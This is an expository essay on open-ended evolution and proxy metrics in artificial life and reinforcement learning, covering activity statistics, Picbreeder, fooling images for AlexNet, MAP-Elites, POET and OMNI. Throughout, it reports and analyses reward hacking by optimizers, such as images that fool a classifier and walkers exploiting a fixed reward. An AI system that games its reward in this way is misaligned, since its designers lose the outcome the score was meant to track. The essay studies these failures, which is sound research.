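Ray described Tierra's communities as showing open-ended evolution. Taylor (2020) disagrees in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, writing that Tierra produced complex and diverse programs early on but later stopped producing significant innovations. He says disappointment with Tierra and similar systems led to the field of open-ended evolution research. Selection for survival can even hinder novelty. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment in which researchers let the mutation rate evolve, and evolution turned mutation off. Because most mutations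 are harmful, this helped in the short run, but it prevented later adaptation.

An open-ended system keeps producing things that an observer finds new and can learn from. To test for this in a limited time, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed activity statistics, which treat persistence as evidence of usefulness. Each component, such as a genotype, has a counter that rises by one for every time step it exists. Useless mutations usually disappear before their counts get high.

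Some components persist by luck, so researchers also run a neutral shadow, a copy of the simulation in which births and deaths happen at the same rate but fall on individuals at random. Suppose hardly any genotype in the shadow lasts 200 steps. A genotype in the real run that reaches 200 probably owes its survival to selection, and researchers then count it as new activity:

new activity at time t = (1/D) × (sum of the counters that have just passed the threshold)

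D is the number of different components present at time t. If new activity never stops and the total of all the counters keeps growing, the system's evolution counts as unbounded.

Packard and John McCaskill applied these statistics to Genelife, a version of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules. Each live cell in Genelife has a genome that sets its local rules. Channon reports in *Editorial Introduction* that new activity stayed positive in several versions of Genelife. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) still calls open-endedness a central challenge for artificial life.

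The statistic can also go up for the wrong reason. A well-adapted program might pick up a useless instruction every few thousand steps. Each longer version would count as a new genotype and last well past the threshold, because the old, useful part of the program would keep it alive. New activity would stay positive even though an observer had nothing more to learn. Counting useful parts instead of whole genotypes would avoid this, but someone would have to decide what counts as a useful part.

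Arend Hintze illustrated a similar difficulty in 2019 with a deliberately simple model. His agents start at the center of a grid and follow a genome written in three symbols, for left, right and forward. Each square is worth points, which are split equally among the agents that cross it. Agents therefore do best by going where others don't, much as in novelty search.

Hintze measured complexity as the compressed size of a genome, and it grew exponentially over the generations. Diversity, measured as the number of edits needed to turn a genome from one run into a genome from another, also grew exponentially. He claimed that the model met all the requirements for open-ended evolution proposed in several earlier publications, but admitted that the resulting behavior was underwhelming. Seeing a few of the routes is enough to understand them all. Part of the problem is that a long string of random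 turns compresses badly, so it scores as more complex than an orderly route of the same length.

Hintze concluded that the field needs better definitions of complexity and diversity, and that open-endedness might then follow without being a goal. Taylor disputes both the claim and the conclusion. He thinks Hintze misread some of the requirements, but his main objection is that the model can only produce more of the same. A symbol for "left" always means left, and the model's world has no physics that would let a combination of moves do something new. Taylor argues that open-endedness requires both continual exploration and the discovery of "door-opening states" that enlarge the space being explored. This explains the model's dullness better than a lack of complexity does, but someone still has to judge whether a state has enlarged the space.

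A system can therefore satisfy the formal criteria for open-endedness and still be dull, so open-endedness can be a hackable proxy. Hintze's model is not a case of hacking, because he built it to make a point and nothing in it selected for compressed size. Hacking would require someone to optimize the measure, for example by adjusting a simulation until its activity statistics looked unbounded. Researchers have begun to automate such adjustments. In *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026) write that complexity scores from neural networks typically drive work on open-ended evolution. They propose a more interpretable score, based on how a system's local rules of change vary across scales of time and space. Researchers who understand a score should find it easier to notice when a dull system scores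 well, but using the score to direct a search still creates pressure to find such systems.

### Rewards that change between generations

A fixed reward can also stop serving its purpose when the environment changes. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated creatures that eat, reproduce, exchange goods and die. They share one policy, which is trained by reinforcement learning. Each creature's reward is the sum of several terms, including food eaten, offspring produced and coins collected, each multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficients started at 1 for reproduction and 0.3 each for food and coins.

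Coins are useless in this world, and gathering them takes time and energy away from eating and reproducing. Bailey rewarded gathering them to give the population a bad habit. Populations that had stopped learning came to no harm with up to 30 coins every ten seconds, but all of them died out at 50 or more. In the main experiment, he started with 10 coins every ten seconds and steadily raised the supply to 107 or 150 after 10,000 simulated seconds.

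In some populations, rewards could change when a creature reproduced. For each source of reward, the mother compared the amount she had collected with the expected amount she had inherited for her age. If she had collected more, she passed on a slightly higher coefficient and a higher expectation for that source. If she had collected less, she passed on lower values for both. The coefficient for pain stayed fixed as a reference point. The shared policy kept learning from the rewards as they changed across generations.

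| Condition | Survived faster rise in coins | Survived slower rise in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewards (four versions, with and without learning and evolution) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Learning with changing rewards | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Learning with changing rewards and evolution | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

In the surviving populations, the coin coefficient fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04. The creatures still picked up coins they came across but no longer gave up food or mating for them. When Bailey made coins nourishing, the coefficient rose to its maximum of 1. When he made them mildly poisonous, it fell to about 0.01, and 9 of 12 populations survived. No population survived a stronger poison. Bailey attributes the extinctions to how fast the poison supply rose, but the supply also rose faster in the runs with stronger poison, so these runs can't separate the effects of speed and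 strength.

The recovery came from natural selection acting on differences in the coin reward that the updating rule produced. As coins became plentiful, many mothers collected more than expected, and the rule then raised the coin reward for their offspring. Some lineages climbed above 0.3 early on, but they declined because creatures that spent their time on coins had fewer offspring, while those that collected less passed on lower coefficients more often.

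The change in the reward was a repair in this case. The original coefficient was harmless while coins were rare but later became deadly, even though the formula had not changed. Keeping the reward fixed defeated its purpose, which was to sustain a population. But the change counts as a repair only because Bailey wanted the population to survive. If he had wanted coins, it would have been a failure, and selection for survival would have favored it just as strongly.

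The fixed reward may not fully explain the collapse, either. Bailey points out that collecting fewer coins would have earned more total reward even under the original coefficients, since a longer life brings more food and offspring and avoids a penalty for early death. The learners didn't find that behavior before their populations collapsed, so on this reading the coins were partly a case of deception.

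Bailey also considered whether learning could hack the changing rewards by steering behavior to raise its own future coefficients. He saw no systematic rise in the coefficients under stable conditions, and suggests that the need to survive may limit hacking. But in some runs with evolution and the slower rise in coins, the creatures evolved into a very large population of small, short-lived individuals that together collected nearly all the coins without dying out. He calls this "reward co-operation" between learning and evolution, and leaves open whether a more complex world would offer more ways to hack.

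## Evolving pictures with people or a classifier as judge

Hintze's agents kept finding new routes long after the routes had stopped being interesting, because nothing in his model depended on whether anyone found them interesting. On Picbreeder, a website that Secretan, Stanley and colleagues presented in 2008, selection depends almost entirely on the interest of visitors, who breed pictures by choosing which ones have offspring. Other researchers have since evolved the same kind of picture with a similarity score or an image classifier in place of the visitors, so we can see how much the results depend on the judge.

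### Picbreeder

Each Picbreeder image comes from its own compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network. The network takes a point's x and y coordinates and its distance from the center, and outputs the brightness or color at that point. Running it at every point produces the picture. Its nodes compute simple functions that make regular patterns easy to draw. A sine, for example, gives repeating stripes. The bell-shaped Gaussian has the same value at x = 0.5 as at x = −0.5, so a node that applies it to x gives a pattern whose left half mirrors its right. Nodes that build on this pattern can inherit the symmetry.

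A visitor sees 15 images and picks one or more as parents. NEAT, the method that also evolved the maze robots, then breeds the next generation from them. The first images come from networks with one hidden node and five connections. Visitors can publish a result they like, and others can breed it further. The published images serve as an archive of parents, chosen by visitors rather than by a formula. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) points out that the site has no target image. A visitor may form a goal during a session, but long lineages pass through many visitors with different motives.

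Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, trace one such lineage, which led to a picture of a skull in 74 generations. Its ancestors resembled a crescent, a donut and a dish. Visitors selected them because they liked them, not to breed a skull. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, add that symmetry and a face with eyes and a mouth appeared in this lineage long before the skull.

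Most CPPNs draw shapeless blobs, yet visitors found thousands of interesting images. Newcomers without a plan often found an appealing image within 10 to 30 generations, while people who set out to breed a flower or a butterfly usually failed.

Reward hacking is hard when visitors only want to see something appealing, because any picture that appeals to them meets that goal. The pictures' meaning still drifts. The person who bred the donut wasn't trying to make a skull, and Picbreeder's designers welcomed such changes of direction. Human selection makes it likely that each picture along the way meant something to somebody, but it doesn't preserve what the first person saw.

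### Turning the pictures into targets

Woolley and Stanley tested whether NEAT could find Picbreeder images again when a program rewarded resemblance to them. They chose six images of varying complexity and ran the search 20 times for each. They kept Picbreeder's networks and mutation code but replaced the visitor's choices with a score, raised the population from 15 to 150, and allowed 30,000 generations.

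The score compares the brightness of each of 128 × 128 pixels, as well as the change in brightness between neighboring pixels. If c is one of these features in the candidate and t is the same feature in the target, their difference counts as

d(c, t) = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|).

The program averages these values over all features to get an error E, and the candidate's fitness is 1 − E². A run succeeded if its fitness exceeded 0.75, which the paper equates with an average difference of 5.75%. That percentage fits a fitness of 1 − E instead. Under the printed formula, a run could succeed with an E of almost 0.5, which allows a difference of about 14% if every feature is equally far off. If the program used that formula, the failures are more striking, because the runs missed an easier target.

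| Target | Runs solved (of 20) | Average generations when solved | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections, re-evolved | Connections, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

The score was usable, since 19 of 20 runs succeeded when Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct network structure for the simplest image and left only its five weights to evolve. They blame the earlier failures on deception. A single visitor had bred the Eye in 12 generations, and the pictures looked nothing like an eye for about the first seven. A more accurate measure of resemblance would have penalized those early pictures even more.

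Even in the successful runs, the re-evolved Crescents needed more than three times as many connections as the original. Woolley and Stanley argue that the score rewards any small patch that increases the resemblance, so the search adds structure one patch at a time and never finds a simple rule for the whole picture.

The Skull took 74 generations of 15 images on Picbreeder, or about 1,100 images, while each failed automated run tried 4.5 million. This comparison favors Picbreeder, because Woolley and Stanley chose the Skull as a target after it had turned up, and the 1,100 images leave out all the lineages that led elsewhere. They admit that breeding the Skull again from scratch would be "virtually impossible" even for a person. They argue that Picbreeder's achievement is producing interesting images steadily, not producing any particular one. This is reasonable, but the automated runs failed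 a different test, and the experiment did not measure how many interesting images they produced along the way.

Having a target also does not cause failure by itself. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reviews later attempts to reproduce Picbreeder images and notes that adding quality diversity helps and that gradient descent on a network with a fixed structure works well. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together in the direction that reduces the error, so it can keep improving the resemblance to the target where random mutation gets stuck. The 2011 result is therefore better evidence about evolving networks toward a single target than about objectives in general.

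### How MAP-Elites works

Quality diversity means searching for many behaviorally different candidates, each the best of its kind. In MAP-Elites, a widely used method of this type, the designer chooses a few features, such as a simulated robot's height and weight, and divides their ranges into cells. Each cell of the resulting grid holds at most one robot. The designer also chooses a quality score, such as speed. The program then follows these steps:

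1. Generate some random candidates and place them in the cells that match their features.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its candidate with small random changes.
3. Measure the new candidate's features, to find its cell, and its quality.
4. Put it in that cell if the cell is empty or holds a worse candidate, and otherwise discard it.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose the cell for short, light robots holds one that moves at 2 meters per second. The program discards a mutant in the same cell that moves at 1.5 meters per second, but if that mutant is tall enough to land in an empty cell instead, the program keeps it as a possible parent.

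MAP-Elites protects stepping stones by never making a slow, tall robot compete with a fast, short one. A lineage can also leave a cell, change in other parts of the grid, and later produce a better solution for the original cell. Unlike novelty search, MAP-Elites does not reward solutions for being unusual.

The grid does not prevent reward hacking, because within each cell the program still maximizes an ordinary proxy. If Karl Sims had sorted his virtual creatures by height and scored them by distance, towers that simply fell over could have filled all the cells for tall creatures.

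### An image classifier as judge

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used MAP-Elites with 1,000 named categories instead of a grid. The judge was AlexNet, a neural network trained on 1.3 million photographs to distinguish the categories, which include starfish, baseballs and lizards. For any image, AlexNet gives each category a confidence, and the 1,000 confidences add up to 100%. The program picked an existing image at random, mutated it, and ran AlexNet on the result. The new image became the champion of every category in which AlexNet gave it a higher confidence than the old champion.

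The same classifier determined both what kind of thing an image showed and how good an example it was, so one error could make both judgments wrong. In the robot grid, by contrast, an error in measuring speed doesn't affect the measurements of height and weight.

Nguyen and colleagues had some reason for hoping to evolve recognizable pictures. When they ran AlexNet on images that people had bred on Picbreeder, its top category was often related to the breeder's name for the picture, so CPPNs could evidently draw things that both people and AlexNet recognized.

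They tested storing each image as a CPPN and as a list of separate pixel values. They repeated the experiment with a smaller classifier, trained on handwritten digits.

| Classifier | Form of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The 88.11% is close to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs. Even the pixel images, which look like static, reached at least 99% in 45 categories. Yet Nguyen and colleagues write that a person who didn't know the labels would not have put the images in those categories. They looked at the images themselves but didn't test other people, so there is no measured recognition rate to compare with the 88.11%. Their judgment is easy to accept for the static, but a test would have been useful for the CPPN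 images, because many contain some trace of their category. The starfish image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the baseball has red stitching on white, and the remote control has a grid of buttons.

These traces suggest that the search exploited the classifier's reliance on distinguishing features. To score well as a starfish, an image needs features that distinguish starfish from the other 999 categories, but it doesn't need the rest of a starfish. Many champions repeated one feature many times. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often fell slightly, even though real objects such as remote controls rarely have so many rows of buttons.

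Their main explanation is that a classifier such as AlexNet estimates p(y | X), the probability of a category y given an image X, but not p(X), the probability that such an image would occur at all. To classify every possible image, it has to divide the whole space of images among its categories, including vast regions far from any photograph. An orange pattern on blue can lie deep in the starfish region simply because it fits the other categories even less. A model that also estimated p(X) could discount such an image as improbable, but in 2014 no such model worked well on images this complex.

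This is clearly reward hacking, because the search raised the classifier's confidence without producing the pictures that confidence was supposed to indicate. It also involves semantic drift, because a score that worked reasonably well on photographs stopped working on the images the search moved toward. The drift was fast with the digit classifier, where every run found unrecognizable images for all ten digits, at 99.99% confidence, in fewer than 50 generations.

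The champions were also diverse, with patterns that differed between categories and between separate runs for the same category. Closely related categories, such as three kinds of lizard, tended to share a pattern. By the classifier's measurements, the method achieved the aim of quality diversity, which is to find many different high-scoring solutions, but this variety did not keep the category names accurate. The variety didn't cause the inaccuracy either, since Nguyen and colleagues got the same result when they evolved images for one category at a time.

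### Repairing the classifier

One possible fix is to train the classifier on its mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues put the fooling images into an extra category, trained a new classifier, and evolved images against that one. They repeated this for 15 rounds with digits. By the end, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and evolution still found new ones that the classifier labeled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

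The repair seemed to work much better on photographs. After one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images, evolution reached a median confidence of only 11.7%, down from 88.1%. But the new classifier also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images into the extra category. It had learned to detect pictures drawn by CPPNs, whether or not they were recognizable. That is useful for keeping such pictures out of a photo collection, but if the classifier judged a search for recognizable CPPN pictures, it would reject many of the ones the designer wanted.

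They also averaged the confidences of three different classifiers. After 4,000 generations, evolution had found images with an average confidence of at least 90% in 231 of the 1,000 categories, and the median confidence was 65.2%.

A classifier that plays no part in the search is more useful as a check. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against one network, then tested them on a second with the same structure but different random starting weights. The two networks agreed on the top category for about 64% of the images, but only about 6% received at least 99% confidence from both. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different structures, agreed on the top category for only about 20%. Disagreement with an independent classifier would therefore cast doubt on many fooling images, but not on those that exploit a weakness both networks share. If the designer adds the independent classifier to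 the score, evolution can adapt to it too, as Ofria's organisms adapted to his test environment.

All these classifiers date from 2014 or earlier, and AlexNet mislabeled more than 40% of ordinary test photographs, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. But the difference between p(y | X) and p(X) affects any judge that only compares categories, however recent.

### The Innovation Engine

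Some champions from the same experiments were successes, in that viewers who know the label can see a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard, a bagel or a strawberry. Nguyen and colleagues built on these images in a companion paper that proposed the Innovation Engine algorithm. Novelty search needs a descriptor, and it is hard to write one for pictures that rewards a new kind of building but not a new pattern of static. The Innovation Engine would instead use a neural network trained to recognize images. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* describes it as novelty search guided by distances in the classifier's latent space, the space of the network's internal summaries of images.

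The version the researchers ran was simpler and close to the fooling experiments, so the search explains little of why one image looks like a bagel and another like a meaningless pattern. Part of the difference comes from how one tests recognition, since people see a strawberry in an image much more easily after reading the word. The type of object probably matters too. A fence or a keyboard is mostly a repeated pattern, which a CPPN draws easily, so an image with the distinguishing features of a fence already looks much like one. An image can have a few distinguishing features of a lizard and still look little like a lizard.

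Nguyen and colleagues also entered some of the images in a selective competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them. This is evidence that people found the images worth looking at, but the museum was selecting art, not checking whether a picture resembled its label, such as "bagel".

### Combining people with novelty search

A person would have noticed that most of these champions looked nothing like their labels, but no one could look at every image in a run. Viewing the 4.5 million images from a single failed Skull run for one second each would take 52 days without a break. Woolley and Stanley cite an estimate that people typically keep up this kind of selection for only 10 to 20 generations per session. Picbreeder got around the limit by spreading the work over many visitors.

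In 2013, Woolley and Stanley tried to reduce the work by combining human selection with novelty search. They returned to the two deceptive mazes. The user saw the paths of 12 robots at a time, picked promising ones, and could then breed them for one generation, start a short novelty search from them, or start an objective-based search to perfect them. Six people who knew evolutionary algorithms each evolved five solutions per maze, and the researchers ran the automated methods 30 times on each maze for comparison.

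| Method | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: average evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search with human selection | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Reward for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Reward for closeness to the goal | 55,066 | solved in only 4 of 30 runs |

People made about 30 choices per run, or roughly one for every 230 robots tested on both mazes. Including the time they spent thinking, they finished in five to seven minutes on average, about three times as fast as novelty search alone. Their networks were also simpler, averaging half a hidden node or fewer, compared with more than three for novelty search.

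Users could see the maze from above, which seems like an unfair advantage. Woolley and Stanley therefore included a search that rewarded robots for passing a series of points along the correct route. This search did about as well as novelty search alone, so knowing the route can't explain all of the users' advantage. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people also notice subtler things, such as a robot that loops or turns back. The runs with human selection left far fewer robots in dead ends. A user would presumably also have rejected robots that twist on the spot.

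But the method is less free of objectives than Woolley and Stanley claim. They had asked the users to solve the mazes, and the users chose the objective-based search for 22% of their decisions on the medium maze and 12% on the hard one. The experiment is evidence that a person who understands the goal can direct a search with a few choices, at least when they can judge a candidate at a glance. Judging a long computer program or a mathematical proof takes much longer, so even 30 choices could be slow.

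Another way to avoid human fatigue is to replace the human visitor with a model. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* does this with vision-language models, which process both images and text, and claims that the resulting pictures are much more interesting than those from earlier automated systems. However, a search may find weaknesses in these models, as it did in AlexNet.

### Inside the networks

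Two networks can draw the same picture but produce different offspring when someone breeds from them. Kumar and colleagues compared the Picbreeder Skull with a copy trained by gradient descent. Because gradient descent failed on the original network's structure, they first rearranged the network into layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the layered structure random weights and trained it to match the original picture. The copy's skull looked identical to the original.

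A CPPN computes an output for every point of a picture, and so does each node inside it, so researchers can display any node's output as an image. In the Picbreeder network, these images were symmetrical from an early layer onward, and different nodes corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the copy, the images were an irregular patchwork, and no symmetry appeared in any of the 12 layers before the output.

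Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network uses separate parts for things that follow one rule, such as the two halves of a face. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. For example, changing the hair color in a picture also changes the trees in the background. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, in which each rule occurs once and independent features have separate controls.

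They then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, another made an eye wink, and the picture usually remained a skull. In the copy, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. Someone who kept breeding from the copy would soon lose the skull, even though a judge who saw only the finished pictures would have rated them equally.

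The copy may contain the same features in a different combination, which looking at single nodes would miss. Kumar and colleagues checked this by recombining the node outputs and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The Picbreeder network still varied sensibly, and the copy still didn't.

It is less clear that the lack of an objective caused the difference. Picbreeder creates offspring by changing weights at random, and its visitors choose among the results. As *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability* points out, people are unlikely to publish descendants of an image if they can't get anything interesting out of it. Picbreeder therefore selected for networks that change well when their weights change, which is what the weight tests measure. Gradient descent only had to match one picture, and nothing in that task rewarded networks that change well. Training a network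 on many different skulls would be a fairer comparison, which Kumar and colleagues suggest as future work.

They also offer other possible causes. Picbreeder's networks start small, and its visitors tend to favor symmetry early, so later features can build on it. The 2011 experiment is some evidence that gradient descent isn't the only cause, since NEAT produced bloated networks when it had a target. But a network's large size is only weak evidence that it is fractured.

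The evidence also comes from only three Picbreeder images. Kumar and colleagues picked the printed weight tests to show each method at its best while remaining typical, though they published the full set. They present the work as a position paper and don't claim that Picbreeder's search is better than ordinary training. Their extension to language models is more speculative. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate methods for the two sums. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from its answers alone whether it has one method or just covers more cases.

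*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) extends the comparison to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Its examples of unified representations are again Picbreeder networks, so the cause is uncertain here too. If these networks forget less, it could be because nobody set them a target, or because Picbreeder's visitors spent many generations discarding images that changed badly.

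## Choosing the next task with POET and OMNI

Picbreeder's visitors bred pictures without a target, but a program can also give its learners specific tasks and keep inventing new ones. An easy task can then prepare a learner for a harder one without anyone planning the sequence. Most randomly invented tasks are trivial or impossible, so the program needs a way to choose which ones to keep.

### How POET works

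Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a program that invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. A short list of numbers describes each course, including the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps and the roughness of the ground. Each course has its own walker, controlled by a small neural network that reads 24 sensor values and drives four joints. POET begins with one flat course and an untrained walker, then repeats four steps:

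1. *Mutate.* From time to time, POET picks courses whose walkers score at least 200 and makes altered copies, for example with slightly wider gaps.
2. *Admit.* It tests a walker on each new course. It rejects the course as too hard if the walker scores below 50 and as too easy if it scores above 300.
3. *Optimize.* It trains every walker on its own course. The training method, called evolution strategies, tries 512 slightly different versions of the network and shifts the weights toward those that scored better.
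4. *Transfer.* It tries out walkers from other courses. If one of them beats the resident walker, either at once or after a single training step, a copy takes over the course.

POET keeps 20 courses active in its main experiment and retires the oldest to make room for new ones. If too many new courses pass the test in step 2, POET favors the most novel ones according to the paper's general description, but admits those with the lowest scores first according to its experimental settings.

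The walker's reward at each time step is

130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in body angle) − 0.00035 × (motor torque),

or −100 if it falls, which ends the attempt. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a total of at least 230.

### Comparison with direct training

Wang and colleagues tested whether walkers needed to train on other courses first. They took courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them, running the same training method five times per course for up to 16,000 steps. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough hills and 13.6 on high stumps. The walkers had learned to move forward and then stand still in front of a dangerous obstacle, because falling carried a 100-point penalty. Their scores stalled far below what a good walker could earn, which makes this a case of deception.

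A hand-built curriculum did better. It started on flat ground and moved the obstacles closer to those of the target course each time the walker scored 200. Wang and colleagues graded the targets by how many of three conditions they met: stumps at least 2.4 high, gaps at least 6 wide, and roughness of at least 4.5. Walkers trained on the curriculum often solved targets that met one condition but fell well short on those that met two or three. POET tested outside walkers on a course roughly 19,000 times per run, and about half of these tests led to a replacement. With transfers switched off, it solved no course that met all three conditions.

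The comparison favors POET in two ways. The targets were courses POET had already solved, much as Woolley and Stanley chose the Skull after someone had bred it. The curriculum also got only as much training as POET had used on the direct line of ancestors leading to the target. That leaves out the branches that led elsewhere, which POET couldn't have known in advance to skip. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen beforehand. The results are better evidence that one run can produce many skills that are hard to train directly.

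### Measuring continued innovation

POET's admission test builds on minimal criterion coevolution, which Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2017. They evolved mazes alongside neural networks that navigate them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. The mazes grew more complex and the networks kept solving them, without an archive or a behavior descriptor. But some existing network had to solve each new maze immediately, so mazes could become harder only by drift, and nothing rewarded a network for improving on a maze it had already solved. POET can admit a course that no walker can finish yet, and it keeps training the walkers.

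The original POET measured a course's novelty by hand-picked features, such as stump height. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) replaced these features with a ranking of all current and archived walkers by how well they perform on the course. They reasoned that a new kind of challenge should change which walkers do well. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground but may step over stumps more easily than any other walker.

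Suppose POET ranks three walkers on each course, giving the best 0.5, the middle one 0 and the worst −0.5. On flat ground, their values are (0.5, 0, −0.5). If a slightly bumpy course leaves the order unchanged, its distance from the flat course is 0, however different it looks. If a course with high stumps reverses the order, the values become (−0.5, 0, 0.5), and its distance from the flat course is √2, or about 1.41. POET also clips very low and very high scores before ranking, so that it ignores differences between walkers that all fail badly or all succeed easily.

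On the original kind of course, this measure needed 82% more computation than the hand-picked features to reach the same diversity and difficulty. But it also works on courses whose relevant features nobody has listed, so Enhanced POET could use CPPNs, the networks that draw Picbreeder's images, to generate the ground.

The researchers also measure whether a run is still producing new challenges, using the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). A course counts if it was neither too hard nor too easy for all the walkers produced so far and POET eventually solves it. In the original POET, the count leveled off after about 20,000 iterations because a few types of regular obstacle allow only so many different courses. In Enhanced POET, it kept rising through all 60,000 iterations, a little more slowly after 30,000. The researchers attribute the slowdown to harder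 courses, which take longer to solve, but they expect even Enhanced POET's world to run out of new challenges eventually.

ANNECS avoids one weakness of the activity statistics used in artificial life, because it does not count useless changes that leave a course just as easy. But the count still depends on how specialized the walkers are. Enhanced POET's walkers tend to specialize in their own courses, so a modest change in the ground may defeat all of them and count as a new challenge, even though one versatile walker would have crossed it easily. The count could then rise for a long time while an observer saw only more bumpy ground.

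### The reward within each course

In POET, the set of tasks is open-ended, but the reward formula never changes. Each walker still has a fixed objective on its course, so reward hacking within a task remains possible.

On one flat course, a walker learned to move forward without fully standing up. With enough training this gait scored 309, well above the 230 needed to solve the course. POET later made a copy of the course with small stumps added and put the same walker on it. The walker often stumbled, but after several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349.

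The crouching walker crossed the ground and scored well, so it had hacked its reward only if the designers wanted it to walk upright. The transfer solved the problem only because the reward formula happened to favor upright walking. If crouching had scored higher, POET would have kept the crouching walker and might have copied it to other courses.

New courses offer some protection against a trick that depends on flat ground, but much less against a fault in the reward formula or the simulator, because every course uses the same formula and simulator.

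### Learning progress and trivial tasks

POET keeps tasks of medium difficulty. Another way to choose tasks is by learning progress, which measures how much a learner's success rate on a task has changed recently:

learning progress = |recent success rate − slower-moving average of that rate|.

If a robot's recent success rate is 40% and the slower average is 25%, its learning progress is 15 percentage points. Tasks that it always fails or always completes score zero. A falling success rate counts as much as a rising one, so the robot also returns to skills it is forgetting.

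Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) point out in *OMNI* that a robot could keep making this kind of progress forever by rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. It could learn each new arrangement, but after the first few it would learn little of use. The twisting robots in the maze raised the same problem.

OMNI, short for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness", asks a language model which tasks are interesting. The rationale is that language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, in which people describe what they find interesting or boring. OMNI first weights every task by learning progress, adjusted to emphasize changes at low success rates and to account for success by chance. It then gives the language model a description of what the world contains and which tasks the learner already does well, and asks which of the other tasks would be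 interesting to learn next. It multiplies the weights of the tasks the model classifies as boring by 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They used 15 tasks that they considered interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, and added 90 boring ones, mostly larger quantities of the same things. If all 105 tasks showed equal learning progress, reducing the weights of the boring ones would cut their share of the training from 86% to about 0.6%. They also added 1,023 tasks that they defined as always failing, which selecting tasks by learning progress should exclude. They ran further tests in BabyAI, a grid of rooms where the learner follows written instructions, and AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen.

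| World | Random choice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: all tasks learned | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter: interesting tasks learned | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI: tasks learned | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR: tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The figures are medians over 10 runs. A task counts as learned at a success rate of 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, and 60% in AI2-THOR.

In Crafter, agents trained with OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks than agents trained with learning progress alone, even though the OMNI agents hardly practiced those tasks. An agent that can collect one piece of wood and make better tools presumably needs little extra practice to collect seven.

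Zhang and colleagues then replaced the language model with an oracle that used their own definition of interesting, and performance barely changed. The model had therefore recovered a distinction that they had built into the test. A short rule could have removed the repeated quantities. The model also worked when the boring tasks were combinations or synonyms of other tasks, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". This is better evidence for using a language model, because a designer would struggle to write a rule for every form of redundancy.

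The learner in Crafter and BabyAI could not exploit the language model's judgments, because it earned its reward by completing tasks. The model only sorted a fixed list of tasks, which nobody had written to be rated interesting. These results show that the model's judgments are useful, but they don't test whether those judgments stay reliable when a system optimizes for them.

### Checks that a model writes

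In the kitchen, GPT-4 also invented the tasks and wrote code to check them. Its large lead over the other methods is weak evidence that choosing interesting tasks helped. The baselines drew random sequences of up to ten conditions, and most of these sequences were too difficult to learn, so GPT-4 may have won simply by suggesting tasks the robot could do.

GPT-4 also translated the baselines' random code into instructions, and at least one printed translation is wrong. The code's final condition was a knife in a pot, but the instruction was to put a spatula in the pot and a knife in the microwave. The reward depended on the code. If such errors were common, they put the baselines at a further disadvantage.

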